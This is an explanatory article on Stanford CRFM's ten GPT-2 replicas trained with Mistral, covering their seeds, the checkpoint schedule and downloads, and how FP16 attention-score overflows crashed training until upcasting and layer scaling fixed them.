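# Stanford's GPT-2 replicas with multiple seeds and training checkpoints

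## What are the Stanford GPT-2 replicas, and why were they made?

The Stanford GPT-2 replicas are ten language models that a team at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) trained and published in 2021. Five of them copy the design of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The other five copy GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.) The team trained all ten on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the text OpenAI had used. Within each size, the models differ in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The team saved about 600 copies of each model during training, as well as the finished one. Stanford CRFM announced the models that August under the title *Mistral – A Journey towards Reproducible Language Model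 Training*. Mistral is the name of the project and its software. Researchers can use the models to study which results would stay the same if someone trained GPT-2 again, and which would change.

### How GPT-2 works

GPT-2 assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. To generate text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

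GPT-2 turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers in the small model and 1,024 in the medium model. The vector goes through a stack of layers (12 in small, 24 in medium), each with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Each part computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. The vector is therefore a running total of its original value and everything the layers have added so far. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, call this total the residual stream.

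Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each attention part consists of several heads that work side by side, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that position. It then takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. The result is the attention score s_ij. A function called the softmax turns scores into attention weights:

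a_ij = exp(s_ij / √d) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and k runs over position i and all earlier positions, because GPT-2 has no access to later tokens. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head uses them to take a weighted average of the values, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position i. Unlike the weights, the attention scores have no upper limit, and oversized scores made some of Stanford's early training runs crash.

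The feed-forward part, also known as a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, handles each position on its own. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write its output as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the residual-stream vector after a normalisation that brings it to a standard scale, W_in and W_out are learned matrices, and b_in and b_out are learned vectors. The function σ is the GeLU, σ(z) = zΦ(z), with Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero.

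A neuron is one hidden unit of this formula. Neuron j has input weights (row j of W_in) and output weights (column j of W_out). Its activation on a given token is the number σ returns for it, and the neuron adds that number times its output weights to the residual stream. So one can study a neuron in two ways, by collecting texts on which its activation is high or by working out from its output weights what effect it has later in the model. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, too many to examine by hand.

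The unembedding, which follows the last layer, is a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model normalises the final residual-stream vector again, takes its dot product with each unembedding vector, and uses a softmax to turn the 50,257 results into probabilities. A neuron whose output weights point in the same direction as the unembedding vector for "cat" therefore directly makes "cat" more likely as the next token when it activates.

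Training starts from random weights. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that came next, and shifts all the weights slightly to raise that probability. A run is this whole process from start to finish, which took 400,000 steps for each replica. The seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the program saves partway through a run.

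This procedure doesn't assign particular roles to particular neurons. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their input and output weights, leaves the layer's output unchanged. Two runs could therefore learn the same neurons in a different order, so anyone comparing runs has to search for matching neurons instead of pairing them by index.

### What OpenAI released, and what it left open

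OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of that February, the company described a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 GB of web text. Out of concern about misuse it held that model back, along with the dataset and the training code, and released only the smallest version. The medium model followed in May and one with 774 million parameters in August, according to the timeline that OpenAI gave six months on. In November OpenAI released the weights of the largest. (The company at first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million parameters, and later as 124 and 355 million. They are the same models.)

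GPT-2's training text, WebText, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three "karma" points there. OpenAI never published the training set. It did release 250,000 documents from the WebText test set to help people build detectors of machine-written text, but these are similar documents that were held out of training. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the lack of a public training set prompted Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen to build OpenWebText, the substitute that Stanford later used.

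OpenAI also did not disclose how long training took or exactly how it went, according to the *GPT-2* model card written by Hugging Face, which hosts the weights for download. The card lists about ten million downloads of GPT-2 small in a month. Users get one finished set of weights per size, with no checkpoints from earlier in training.

One set of trained weights is enough for using GPT-2 small, but not for telling which of its features would appear again if it were retrained from different starting weights. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron in OpenAI's GPT-2 small that becomes active on the names of chemical elements. GPT-2's design and training text might produce such a neuron every time, or it might be an accident of one set of starting weights. Further study of the same trained weights can't settle which. The larger versions of GPT-2 don't help much, because they differ from GPT-2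 small in both size and starting weights. If the neuron were absent from GPT-2 medium, either difference could be the reason.

The researcher also cannot tell from the final weights when the neuron appeared. It might have formed in the first thousand steps or near the end, gradually or all at once, before or after the other parts of the model that depend on it.

The worry about accidents is justified. In the paper that introduced the PolyPythias, a later set of 45 training runs of another family of small language models, van der Wal (2025) and six co-authors cite earlier work in which merely changing the seed gave significantly different results. They add that researchers still lacked the means to study this systematically, especially for models of GPT-2's general type. Their paper came four years after Stanford's release, which suggests that people rarely pay to repeat the same training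 run several times.

### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues on the inner workings of neural networks, had proposed an answer to the question about accidents. It describes a network as made of features, which are directions in its activations that represent some property of the input, and circuits, which are features connected by weights. Its third claim, the universality hypothesis, is that "[a]nalogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." If the hypothesis is right, separate training runs converge on similar solutions, and a good way to find the important parts of a model is to look for those that recur across runs.

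Gurnee and colleagues call the claim speculative but explain how it affects the way researchers should study models. If it largely holds, a detailed analysis of one model carries over to others, and researchers might one day compile something like a periodic table of circuits to consult for each new model. If every model has its own circuits, it makes little sense to spend months analysing one by hand, and the effort would be better spent on automated methods that work on any model. If only some features recur, those are probably the more fundamental ones, and researchers should study them first.

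The evidence before Gurnee and colleagues' study was mixed, and most of it came from models that process images. They cite one study that found very low similarity between networks with different starting weights, and another showing that a simple linear map could join parts of different networks with little loss in performance.

Part of the difficulty is that "similar" can mean several things. Two networks may make the same predictions, use the same computational steps to reach them, hold the same information internally, or contain individual parts that do the same specialised job. Networks can be similar in any of the first three ways without having matching parts. In one of the cited studies, networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces (roughly, the same information), but the individual directions within them differed. The work on neurons in the Stanford replicas concerns the last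 and strictest kind of similarity, whether a single neuron in one run has a counterpart in another.

The replicas offer about the most favorable conditions possible for that test. Gurnee and colleagues assume that a new seed is the smallest change one can make between two models. If so, the similarity among replicas of the same size gives a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect between models that also differ in size, data or design. A neuron that doesn't recur even among these replicas is unlikely to be universal.

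### Why Stanford trained GPT-2 again

Other groups had already copied GPT-2 by 2021, and OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them by August 2019. Companies had also trained much larger models, including GPT-3, but many had not published their training code, data sources or full implementation details. Open projects such as EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, did release their models. Stanford CRFM's complaint was that existing efforts concentrated on producing useful models, while few people were studying the process that produces them. The team still considered those models valuable, and it used EleutherAI's code and advice throughout.

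The group, called Propulsion, was CRFM's development team. Siddharth Karamcheti and Laurel Orr are listed first among the fourteen authors, who also include senior Stanford researchers such as Percy Liang, Christopher Potts and Dan Jurafsky. Their stated goal was to make it easier for academics to answer scientific questions about language models, such as how training data affects a model, rather than to build the biggest model or write the fastest code. They released the ten models to encourage research on the effects of randomness and on how models change during training.

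The team had seven aims for the software. Simplicity came first, since the intended users included colleagues in law, social science and medicine with no background in large computing systems. Flexibility meant that a researcher should be able to change the code within a day to try out an idea. Transparency meant clear documentation of every rule of thumb for preparing data and keeping training stable. Reproducibility meant keeping all the settings that matter cleanly separated, so that others could easily repeat a run. The remaining three were community (building on tools and datasets that others already share), pedagogy (code that can teach newcomers) and scalability (the hope that the same software would one day train larger models).

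The team chose which software to build on based on these aims. Writing everything from scratch would have taken a lot of work, and the result would have been hard to maintain. Megatron-LM, the training code of the chipmaker NVIDIA, was fast and had already been used to train very large models, but the team found it somewhat opaque and hard to modify. EleutherAI's GPT-Neo was fast too, but it was changing quickly and relied on an unfamiliar programming library. It also relied on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which the team could not count on having because its funding was unsettled.

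That left Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library, which most language researchers already knew. Choosing it was risky because, to the team's knowledge, nobody had used it for large-scale training from scratch. Most of their colleagues used it to adapt or test finished models. Even BigScience, a Hugging Face research project, had picked a variant of Megatron-LM for its attempt at a model the size of GPT-3. The team counted on the library's large, helpful community.

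Building on Hugging Face's Transformers library led to some months of crashing runs, and the Stanford team found the fixes in the code behind the two alternatives they had passed over. Stanford CRFM's *Differences between Mistral and Hugging Face* explains that Mistral extends Transformers rather than replacing it. The choice also had a lasting benefit, because Hugging Face added the stability fixes to its own library, where anyone training a GPT-2 model can switch them on.

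### Two projects called Mistral

Stanford's *Mistral* project has no connection with the French company Mistral AI. Stanford CRFM's code repository opens with a definition of the mistral, "a strong and cool northwesterly wind that builds as it moves". The company released its first large language model, Mistral 7B, in autumn 2023 (on 10 October, according to Hugging Face), more than two years after Stanford's announcement.

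The shared name has since led to an error in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page, which users of the replicas are likely to read. The page advises readers to turn on two settings to apply "the training stability improvements from Mistral". Those improvements are Stanford's, but the word "Mistral" links to Hugging Face's *Mistral* page, which is about the company's Mistral 7B. An older version of the documentation linked correctly to Stanford's code repository, and Hugging Face's *Update Model card for GPT2* introduced the wrong link when it rewrote the page. The replicas are on Hugging Face under the account stanford-crfm, not under mistralai, which holds the company's models.

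## How were the ten models trained, and what was released?

The stanford-crfm account has one repository for each replica. Stanford named the small models after television series and the medium ones after Tolkien characters, with initials running from A to E in each size. Papers often use just the letter, and TransformerLens, a library for studying the insides of language models, does too. Its stanford-gpt2-small-a is Alias, and its stanford-gpt2-medium-a is Arwen. The number after the x in a repository's name is the seed, and both sizes use the same five seeds.

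| Run | Size | Seed | Letter | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | small, 124M | 21 | a | alias-gpt2-small-x21 |
| Battlestar | small, 124M | 49 | b | battlestar-gpt2-small-x49 |
| Caprica | small, 124M | 81 | c | caprica-gpt2-small-x81 |
| Darkmatter | small, 124M | 343 | d | darkmatter-gpt2-small-x343 |
| Expanse | small, 124M | 777 | e | expanse-gpt2-small-x777 |
| Arwen | medium, 355M | 21 | a | arwen-gpt2-medium-x21 |
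| Beren | medium, 355M | 49 | b | beren-gpt2-medium-x49 |
| Celebrimbor | medium, 355M | 81 | c | celebrimbor-gpt2-medium-x81 |
| Durin | medium, 355M | 343 | d | durin-gpt2-medium-x343 |
| Eowyn | medium, 355M | 777 | e | eowyn-gpt2-medium-x777 |

Some papers list the same models as having 160 and 410 million parameters, probably because they count one matrix twice. GPT-2 uses this matrix both to turn tokens into vectors at the start and as the unembedding at the end. In GPT-2 small, it has 50,257 × 768 entries, or 38.6 million, so counting it twice raises the total from 124 million to 163 million. In GPT-2 medium, the total rises from 355 million to 406 million.

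The file sizes support the lower figures. The weights file in Stanford CRFM's *alias-gpt2-small-x21* is 261 MB. At two bytes each, 124 million parameters take 249 MB, and stored attention masks account for the other 12 MB. With 163 million parameters, the file would be over 325 MB. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* gives a third figure for GPT-2 small, 80 million, which is roughly the count without the embeddings.

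### The training recipe

All ten models were trained on OpenWebText, which contains about eight million web pages. Stanford CRFM's *Source code for src.corpora.tokenization_utils* joins the tokenized pages end to end and cuts the result into sequences of equal length. For the replicas, that length was 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 can process at once. A sequence can therefore begin in the middle of one page and end in an unrelated one. The code puts no marker between the two, and GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add one by default.

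Stanford's announcement doesn't give the batch size, the number of sequences the model sees in one step. It was probably 512. That is the figure in Levanter's *In-Depth Configuration*, a guide to the software with which Stanford later replaced Mistral. The guide's example trains GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, with the same peak learning rate and weight decay as Mistral's own example. If the replicas used 512 as well, each of them processed

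512 × 1,024 × 400,000 ≈ 210 billion tokens.

OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens, so that makes about 23 passes over the dataset. Readers can check the batch size in the training arguments file in the Alias repository, which should list how many sequences each GPU processed at a time and how many of these rounds made up a step.

Stanford CRFM's *Training On Multiple Nodes With DeepSpeed* includes a settings file for GPT-2 small. It specifies AdamW, a standard rule for updating weights. AdamW starts from the gradient g of each weight w, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. (The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.) For every weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly in the first steps, the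 update is

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

w ← w − η [m / (√v + 10⁻⁸) + 0.1w]

Dividing by √v keeps changes to different weights at a similar scale, even when their gradients differ greatly. The term 0.1w is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

The learning rate η sets the size of the update. In the settings file it climbs to 0.0006 over the first 4,000 steps and then falls in a straight line to zero. The climb is much steeper at the start than at the end, because DeepSpeed, the Microsoft library that Mistral uses to spread training over several GPUs, makes the rate grow with the logarithm of the number of updates t:

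η = 0.0006 × ln(t) / ln(4,000)

The learning rate reaches half its peak after 63 updates, whereas a linear increase would take 2,000. The training log of a short tutorial run on the same page fits the formula, with a rate of 0.000354 after 133 updates. These settings apply only to the small models. Larger models usually train at a lower rate, so the medium replicas may have had a lower peak.

Training also used dropout at a rate of 0.1, which means that at certain points in the network, the program set a random tenth of the values to zero at each step. This discourages the model from depending too much on any one value. Most of the calculations used 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16) to save time and memory, and a modified attention calculation kept the runs from crashing.

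The model card for Alias lists its hardware only as "More information needed", but the size of its saved files suggests that it probably trained on 16 GPUs. DeepSpeed divides the optimizer state equally among the GPUs. This state consists of AdamW's two averages and a full-precision copy of the weights, which together take up 12 bytes per parameter, or about 1.49 GB for GPT-2 small. Each optimizer file in Stanford CRFM's *alias-gpt2-small-x21* is 93.3 MB, a sixteenth of that total. Stanford's tutorial also uses 16 GPUs, in two machines of eight. The other nine runs may have used a different number, since Stanford CRFM wrote that its code could train these models on varying numbers of GPUs.

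### What the seed controlled

The seed determined the starting weights, the order of the training text and the values that dropout set to zero. The code in Stanford CRFM's *training_args.py* passes the same seed to the general training routine and the part that orders the data, although this code comes from a somewhat later version of Mistral than the 2021 runs. Stanford saved every model before its first training step, so anyone can check the starting weights by downloading two of these untrained models and comparing them.

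After 23 passes, each replica had trained on practically all of OpenWebText, so the seed changed the order of the texts but made almost no difference to which texts were included.

Each model used a single seed for its starting weights, the order of its training text and dropout. If a neuron appears in Alias but not in Battlestar, researchers can't tell from the two finished models which of these caused the difference. They would need further runs that changed one and kept the others fixed.

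A small model and a medium model with the same seed are not a matched pair. Alias (small) and Arwen (medium) both have seed 21, but their weight matrices have different shapes, so they could not have started from the same weights. At most, they were trained on the text in the same order.

### The checkpoint schedule

Stanford saved checkpoints often at the beginning of each run and much less often later.

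| Steps | Interval | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 10 to 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 150 to 2,000 | 50 | 38 |
| 2,100 to 20,000 | 100 | 180 |
| 21,000 to 400,000 | 1,000 | 380 |
| Total | | 609 |

Stanford gives the number of checkpoints per model as 600 in the code repository and as both "600+" and 610 in the announcement. The schedule in the repository produces 608. According to a comment in Stanford CRFM's *Source code for src.core.callbacks*, the program saves step 0 separately, which makes 609. The figure of 600 is evidently rounded, but the reason for the extra checkpoint in 610 is unclear. A sample file in Stanford CRFM's *Configuration* also saves every two steps up to step 10, which would bring the total to 613, but that file is for a small demonstration model. The upload history in Stanford CRFM's *alias-gpt2-small-x21* (2022) runs to 13 pages of 50 entries, so Alias at least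 has more than 600 uploads.

Of the 609 checkpoints, 229 come from the first 20,000 steps, the 5% of training when a model changes fastest. An untrained GPT-2 spreads its probability almost evenly over the 50,257 tokens, which gives a loss of about ln 50,257 = 10.8. In Stanford's tutorial run, the loss was down to 6.6 after 150 steps, equivalent to choosing among about 730 equally likely tokens. A finished GPT-2 small has a loss of around 3 on web text, equivalent to about 20 tokens, so more than half of the improvement can come in the first 150 steps. The tutorial run used a much smaller dataset, and the replicas' exact numbers will differ, but a language model's loss typically falls steeply at first and then slowly for a long time.

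If Stanford had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps throughout training, the first one after the start would have come when the model had already trained on half a billion tokens. Researchers would have had no checkpoints between the random initial weights and a model that had learned a good deal of English. Saving every 10 steps throughout would have filled that gap but produced 40,000 checkpoints per run. At the average size of Stanford's checkpoints, the ten runs would have filled about 1,400 terabytes.

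The schedule still limits what researchers can see late in training. If a neuron changes its role within a few hundred steps around step 200,000, researchers can see its role before and after the change, but not the transition.

The step numbers of the earliest checkpoints may also overstate how many updates the models had received. When FP16 calculations overflow, DeepSpeed skips the update but still counts the step. It skipped 17 of the first 150 steps in the tutorial run. Skips tend to come at the start, while the software is still finding a scale for the numbers that avoids overflow. If the replicas began the same way, the checkpoint at step 10 may contain the same weights as the one at step 0.

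### What can be downloaded

In August 2021, Stanford CRFM released a small subset of the checkpoints and invited researchers to ask for the rest. The full set was 22 TB, which CRFM found expensive to host without download limits. It was later uploaded to Hugging Face, where many of the uploads for Alias date from 2 February 2022.

Each checkpoint is now a branch, a separately named version of the files in a run's repository. For example, the branch checkpoint-300000 of battlestar-gpt2-small-x49 holds Battlestar after 300,000 steps. The main branch of the Alias repository has the finished model. A file in the Mistral code repository lists every run and step, which is useful for scripts that fetch many checkpoints. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* lists download sizes of 1.8 GB for a small model and 4.9 GB for a medium one, but the weights are only a fraction of that. At 261 MB each, the weights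 of all 609 Alias checkpoints would take up about 159 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Alias is licensed under Apache 2.0, which allows people to modify and redistribute the model, including commercially.

Most of the original 22 TB was probably optimizer state, because the total averages 3.6 GB for each of some 6,100 checkpoints, several times what the weights need. Researchers can examine a model without the optimizer state, but they need all of it to continue a run exactly where it stopped. For the final checkpoint of Alias, the repository has only eight of the expected 16 optimizer files. Perhaps two machines each saved eight and Stanford uploaded only one machine's set. Researchers can still train Alias further from its final weights with a fresh optimizer, but the result would differ from what the original run would have produced.

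Stanford also released training dashboards and logs, including those for the failed runs. They record the loss, the size of the activations in each layer, the size of the gradients and the time taken. The dashboards are on Weights & Biases, a commercial service for tracking training runs, so access depends on Stanford keeping them public there. Alias has a rough backup on Hugging Face, a 14.6 MB file in which the training program recorded the run. The ten repositories don't include the failed runs, so the dashboards and logs are the main evidence of what went wrong.

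### From Mistral to Levanter

Stanford has since moved on from the Mistral code. In June 2023, Hall, Zhou and Liang presented Levanter, a new program for training language models, and described Mistral as an earlier release. Levanter uses JAX, a numerical library from Google, instead of DeepSpeed and Hugging Face's Transformers.

Levanter is designed for exact repeatability. With the same code, data and hardware configuration, a run produces identical results down to the last bit, even after interruptions. A seed alone doesn't guarantee this in Mistral, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the tiny rounding differences grow over thousands of steps. Retraining Alias with seed 21 might therefore produce a slightly different model.

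Some researchers kept using Mistral to train their own models. For *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 models on English text they had shuffled or altered until it no longer resembled a possible human language. Levanter's example for GPT-2 small still turns on the setting that divides attention scores by the layer number, which was one of the changes Stanford had made to stop the crashes.

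## Why did training runs crash, and what stopped the crashes?

Some of Stanford's early runs crashed because attention scores grew past 65,504, the largest number that FP16 can hold. The team stopped the crashes by computing the scores in FP32 and dividing them by the layer number. Switching to FP32 would probably have been enough. Dividing by the layer number makes the replicas compute attention differently from OpenAI's GPT-2.

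### How FP16 training works

FP16 numbers take up half as much memory as FP32 numbers. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) states that FP16 arithmetic was two to eight times as fast as FP32 on the GPUs of the time. It also shows how to do most of the training in FP16, without losing accuracy, by keeping a few critical parts in FP32.

One of those parts is the full-precision (FP32) copy of the weights in the optimizer state. The program applies its updates to this copy because many of them are so small that they would be lost in FP16. For example, FP16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0003 to a weight of 1 gives 1. When Narang and colleagues trained a speech-recognition model without the FP32 copy, the relative loss in accuracy was 80%.

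Gradients have a similar problem. Any number smaller than 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006, becomes zero in FP16, and many gradients are that small. Loss scaling avoids this by multiplying the loss by a number S before the program computes the gradients. This makes every gradient S times as large, and the program divides by S afterwards. One of the object-detection models that Narang and colleagues tested failed to train in FP16 without loss scaling. With S set to just 8, it did as well as in FP32.

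Choosing S is a balancing act, as *Adaptive Loss Scaling for Mixed Precision Training* (2019) explains. If S is too small, gradients vanish, and if it is too large, they overflow. Most training programs therefore adjust S as they go, which is known as dynamic loss scaling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the procedure, which works like this:

1. The program rounds the FP32 weights to FP16, runs the model on a batch and computes the loss.
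2. It multiplies the loss by S, for example 2¹⁵ = 32,768.
3. It computes the gradients in FP16, all of them S times too large.
4. It divides the gradients by S and checks them for infinities and undefined values.
5. If it finds any, it skips the update and lowers S, usually by half. Otherwise it updates the FP32 weights.
6. After a set number of steps in a row without an overflow, it raises S.

S often starts far too high. AMD's *Megatron backend configuration reference*, a guide to training software based on Megatron-LM, lists a default starting value of 2³² (4,294,967,296). Lowering it to 2¹⁵ takes 17 halvings, with one step skipped for each, which probably explains the 17 skipped steps in Stanford's tutorial run. These skips are harmless. The crashes came from an overflow that no value of S could prevent.

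### From a large score to a crash

In both sizes of GPT-2, queries and keys have 64 entries. Suppose that every entry of one query and one key is 32. Their dot product is

64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536,

which is just above the limit of 65,504, so FP16 records it as infinity. The next operation is to divide by √64 = 8. That would have brought the score down to a harmless 8,192, but infinity divided by 8 is still infinity.

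Dividing the key by 8 before multiplying avoids the overflow, because the key's entries become 4 and the product is 64 × 32 × 4 = 8,192. The default GPT-2 code in Hugging Face's *modeling gpt2* multiplies before dividing.

One pair of large entries can be enough to overflow FP16. If the query and the key both have a 256 in the same position, their product alone is 65,536. GPUs can add up the 64 products in FP32, as Narang and colleagues recommended, but this doesn't prevent the overflow because the program still stores the total in FP16.

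The infinite score then goes into the softmax. Software usually subtracts the largest score from all the scores before applying exp, to keep the results small. With an infinite score, this subtracts infinity from infinity, which is undefined. Computers record the result as NaN, "not a number", and almost any calculation involving a NaN gives another NaN. The softmax divides by a sum that now includes a NaN, so all the attention weights for that query become NaN. The NaNs then spread to the residual stream at that position, to every later position that attends to it, to the loss for the whole batch, and to the gradients.

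Dynamic loss scaling can't fix this overflow. When the program finds NaNs, it skips the update and lowers S. But S multiplies the loss, which the program computes after the attention scores, so lowering S doesn't change the scores. Training can carry on if the next batch doesn't overflow. Once nearly every batch overflows, the run is stuck, because skipping the updates keeps the weights that produce the oversized scores.

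A single bad attention score is enough to crash a run. For one sequence of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2 small computes about 76 million usable scores (144 heads with 524,800 pairs of positions each), and GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, computes about 202 million.

A model can have very large attention scores and still predict well, as long as the number format can represent them. The softmax depends only on the differences between a query's scores, so adding 10,000 to all of them doesn't change its output.

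### How the team found the cause

Stanford CRFM had expected some trouble, since large models of this type are known for unstable training. Runs crashed even though CRFM had taken the usual precautions, including gradually increasing the learning rate at the start and using settings from papers and public code.

The team found the first clue in its logs of activation sizes. In some runs, the values in the attention calculation grew until they overflowed. The overflows happened at different points in different runs. The problem was more pronounced in larger models, but some runs of GPT-2 small crashed too.

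The team searched its code for mistakes and compared experiences with other groups at Stanford, but found nothing obvious. It knew that the model trained properly with full precision (FP32) throughout and frequently failed without it. This suggested that the problem was the number format rather than the training text or the design of GPT-2.

People outside the group mostly suggested different training settings. The team tried changing the learning rate, AdamW's two averaging factors (its betas) and the weight decay, but none of these changes stopped the crashes. Stanford CRFM doesn't give the values it tried, so it is hard to say whether a much lower learning rate would have prevented the crashes but slowed training.

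The team then searched the code of GPT-Neo and Megatron-LM for anything related to FP16. GPT-Neo's own code had nothing obvious, but it imported its attention function from Mesh-TensorFlow, and that function had an option to compute the dot products in FP32, which is known as upcasting. The option was on by default, so it protected GPT-Neo's users even if they did not know about the problem. Megatron-LM's code had signs of the same problem and a second remedy, layer scaling.

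Stanford CRFM thought the fixes made sense, but it was bothered that people could only learn about them by digging through code. The GPT-3 paper, for example, doesn't mention which precision OpenAI used or whether it upcast some operations. Without such details, the next group could run into the same problem.

A similar case came up a month later, when BigScience was having trouble with numerical instability in a model of 104 billion parameters. One of its developers, stas00 (2021), passed on a suggestion to scale down the queries and keys before multiplying them. With 64-entry heads, this leaves room for dot products eight times as large, but scores that keep growing would still overflow eventually.

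### Upcasting and layer scaling

Megatron-LM's layer scaling protects a product that stays in FP16. In layer ℓ, counted from 1, the code divides the query and the key each by √(ℓ√d), so their dot product comes out as

q_i · k_j / (ℓ√d).

The deeper the layer, the more room this leaves below the FP16 limit. The program then converts the result to FP32, multiplies it by ℓ and applies the softmax. The two operations cancel:

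softmax(ℓ × q_i · k_j / (ℓ√d)) = softmax(q_i · k_j / √d).

Apart from rounding, layer scaling does not change the attention weights. It is like measuring in kilometers to keep the numbers small, then converting back to meters.

Mistral adopted both upcasting and layer scaling but left out the multiplication. Its attention weights are

a_ij = exp(s_ij / (ℓ√d)) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / (ℓ√d)),

where s_ij is again the dot product of query i and key j, and the program does the whole calculation in FP32. Users of Hugging Face's library can switch this on with two settings, both off by default. The first, `reorder_and_upcast_attn`, moves the dot product and the softmax to FP32. The second, `scale_attn_by_inverse_layer_idx`, divides by the layer number. The code counts layers from 0, so it divides by the index plus one. It never multiplies by that number again before the softmax.

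| Code | Dot product | Divides by ℓ | Multiplies by ℓ before softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, default settings | FP16 | no | no |
| Mesh-TensorFlow, as used by GPT-Neo | FP32 | no | no |
| Megatron-LM with layer scaling | FP16 | yes | yes |
| Mistral | FP32 | yes | no |

(The precision in the first row is for mixed-precision training in FP16.)

The omission may have been an oversight. Stanford CRFM's account of Megatron-LM mentions only the division. So does NVIDIA's description of the option in *core.transformer.transformer_config*, which presents it as a way to make FP16 training more stable. In the code that introduced the option, the multiplication was in a different function from the division, so a reader could easily miss it.

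Leaving out the division by layer number changes what the model computes. Suppose a query can attend to two tokens whose scores differ by 16. Dividing the scores by √64 = 8 reduces the difference to 2, and the softmax gives the two tokens 88% and 12% of the attention. In layer 12 of a replica, the program also divides by 12, which reduces the difference to 1/6 and changes the split to 54% and 46%.

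A model can compensate for layer scaling by learning larger query and key weights. If those in layer 12 produce dot products 12 times as large, the attention weights are the same as without scaling, so the replicas can in principle learn everything an ordinary GPT-2 can. But training may well take a different path, because the deeper layers start from the same small random weights as the others and need larger ones to get equally sharp attention, while weight decay shrinks weights. The finished weights also depend on the division, so anyone loading or analysing the replicas has to take it into account.

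With upcasting in place, layer scaling wasn't needed to keep the scores in range. Even if every entry of a query and a key were 65,504, the largest value FP16 allows, their dot product would be about 2.7 × 10¹¹, far below FP32's maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The queries and keys could still overflow, since the program computes them in FP16, but layer scaling doesn't prevent that either. Perhaps layer scaling made training steadier in some other way, but we can't tell, because Stanford CRFM doesn't report any runs with only one of the two changes.

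The "reorder" in the first setting's name probably doesn't matter much either, because FP32 has enough range for either order of scaling and multiplying. Hugging Face says the setting scales the keys before the dot product, but the code passes the scale factor to the routine that multiplies the matrices. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, warn that a similar routine in NVIDIA's library applies the factor only after multiplying, which can cause instability.

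Layer scaling without upcasting would have been a poor fix in Hugging Face's library. By default, the library computes the dot product in FP16 before dividing by √d and the layer number, so a score too large for FP16 becomes infinite before it can be scaled down.

### Low loss scales in some finished runs

After these changes, Stanford CRFM could train both sizes of GPT-2 reliably. The runs converged, but the team wrote that many might still have "structural flaws", because S was noticeably lower in some runs than in others. The team didn't know whether other groups' models had the same problem, or how it would affect people using them.

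S is informative because of how dynamic loss scaling sets it. The program keeps raising S until something overflows, then backs off. Over time, S therefore hovers around the highest value the run can tolerate, roughly

S ≈ 65,504 / (largest gradient in the calculation).

The largest gradients are around 2 if S settles at 32,768, and around 64 if it settles at 1,024. These include the gradients for activations, which the program computes on the way to the gradients for the weights. A low S can therefore mean that some part of the model reacts very strongly to small changes. It can also come from occasional overflows on unusual batches, each of which cuts S again before it has recovered.

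A low S could also harm training, because the program loses any gradient smaller than 2⁻²⁴/S. The cutoff is 2⁻³⁹ at S = 32,768 and 2⁻³⁴, or 32 times as high, at S = 1,024. The harm depends on how many useful gradients fall between these cutoffs. In the object-detection model that failed without loss scaling, Narang and colleagues found that gradients between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴ were important and that smaller ones were irrelevant. Nobody seems to have made the same measurement for the replicas.

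The evidence for flaws is therefore indirect. S is one number for the whole model, so it can't show which layer produced the large gradients, and a run with a low S may still produce as good a model as the others. Stanford CRFM also didn't name the runs it meant, or say whether "many" meant many of the ten released models or many of all the runs that had converged.

No published work appears to identify the affected runs or test whether they are worse. Identifying them would be fairly easy, since Stanford CRFM pointed readers to its training dashboards for the loss scales. A researcher could then check whether the runs with low loss scales also stand out among the finished models, for example in their loss or in how many of their neurons have counterparts in other runs. With five runs per size, only a large effect would be convincing.

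### Growing scores since 2021

Stanford CRFM ended its account by asking when this kind of instability arises, whether BF16 would solve it, whether a change to the model's design could prevent it without hurting performance, and whether training in 8 bits was possible.

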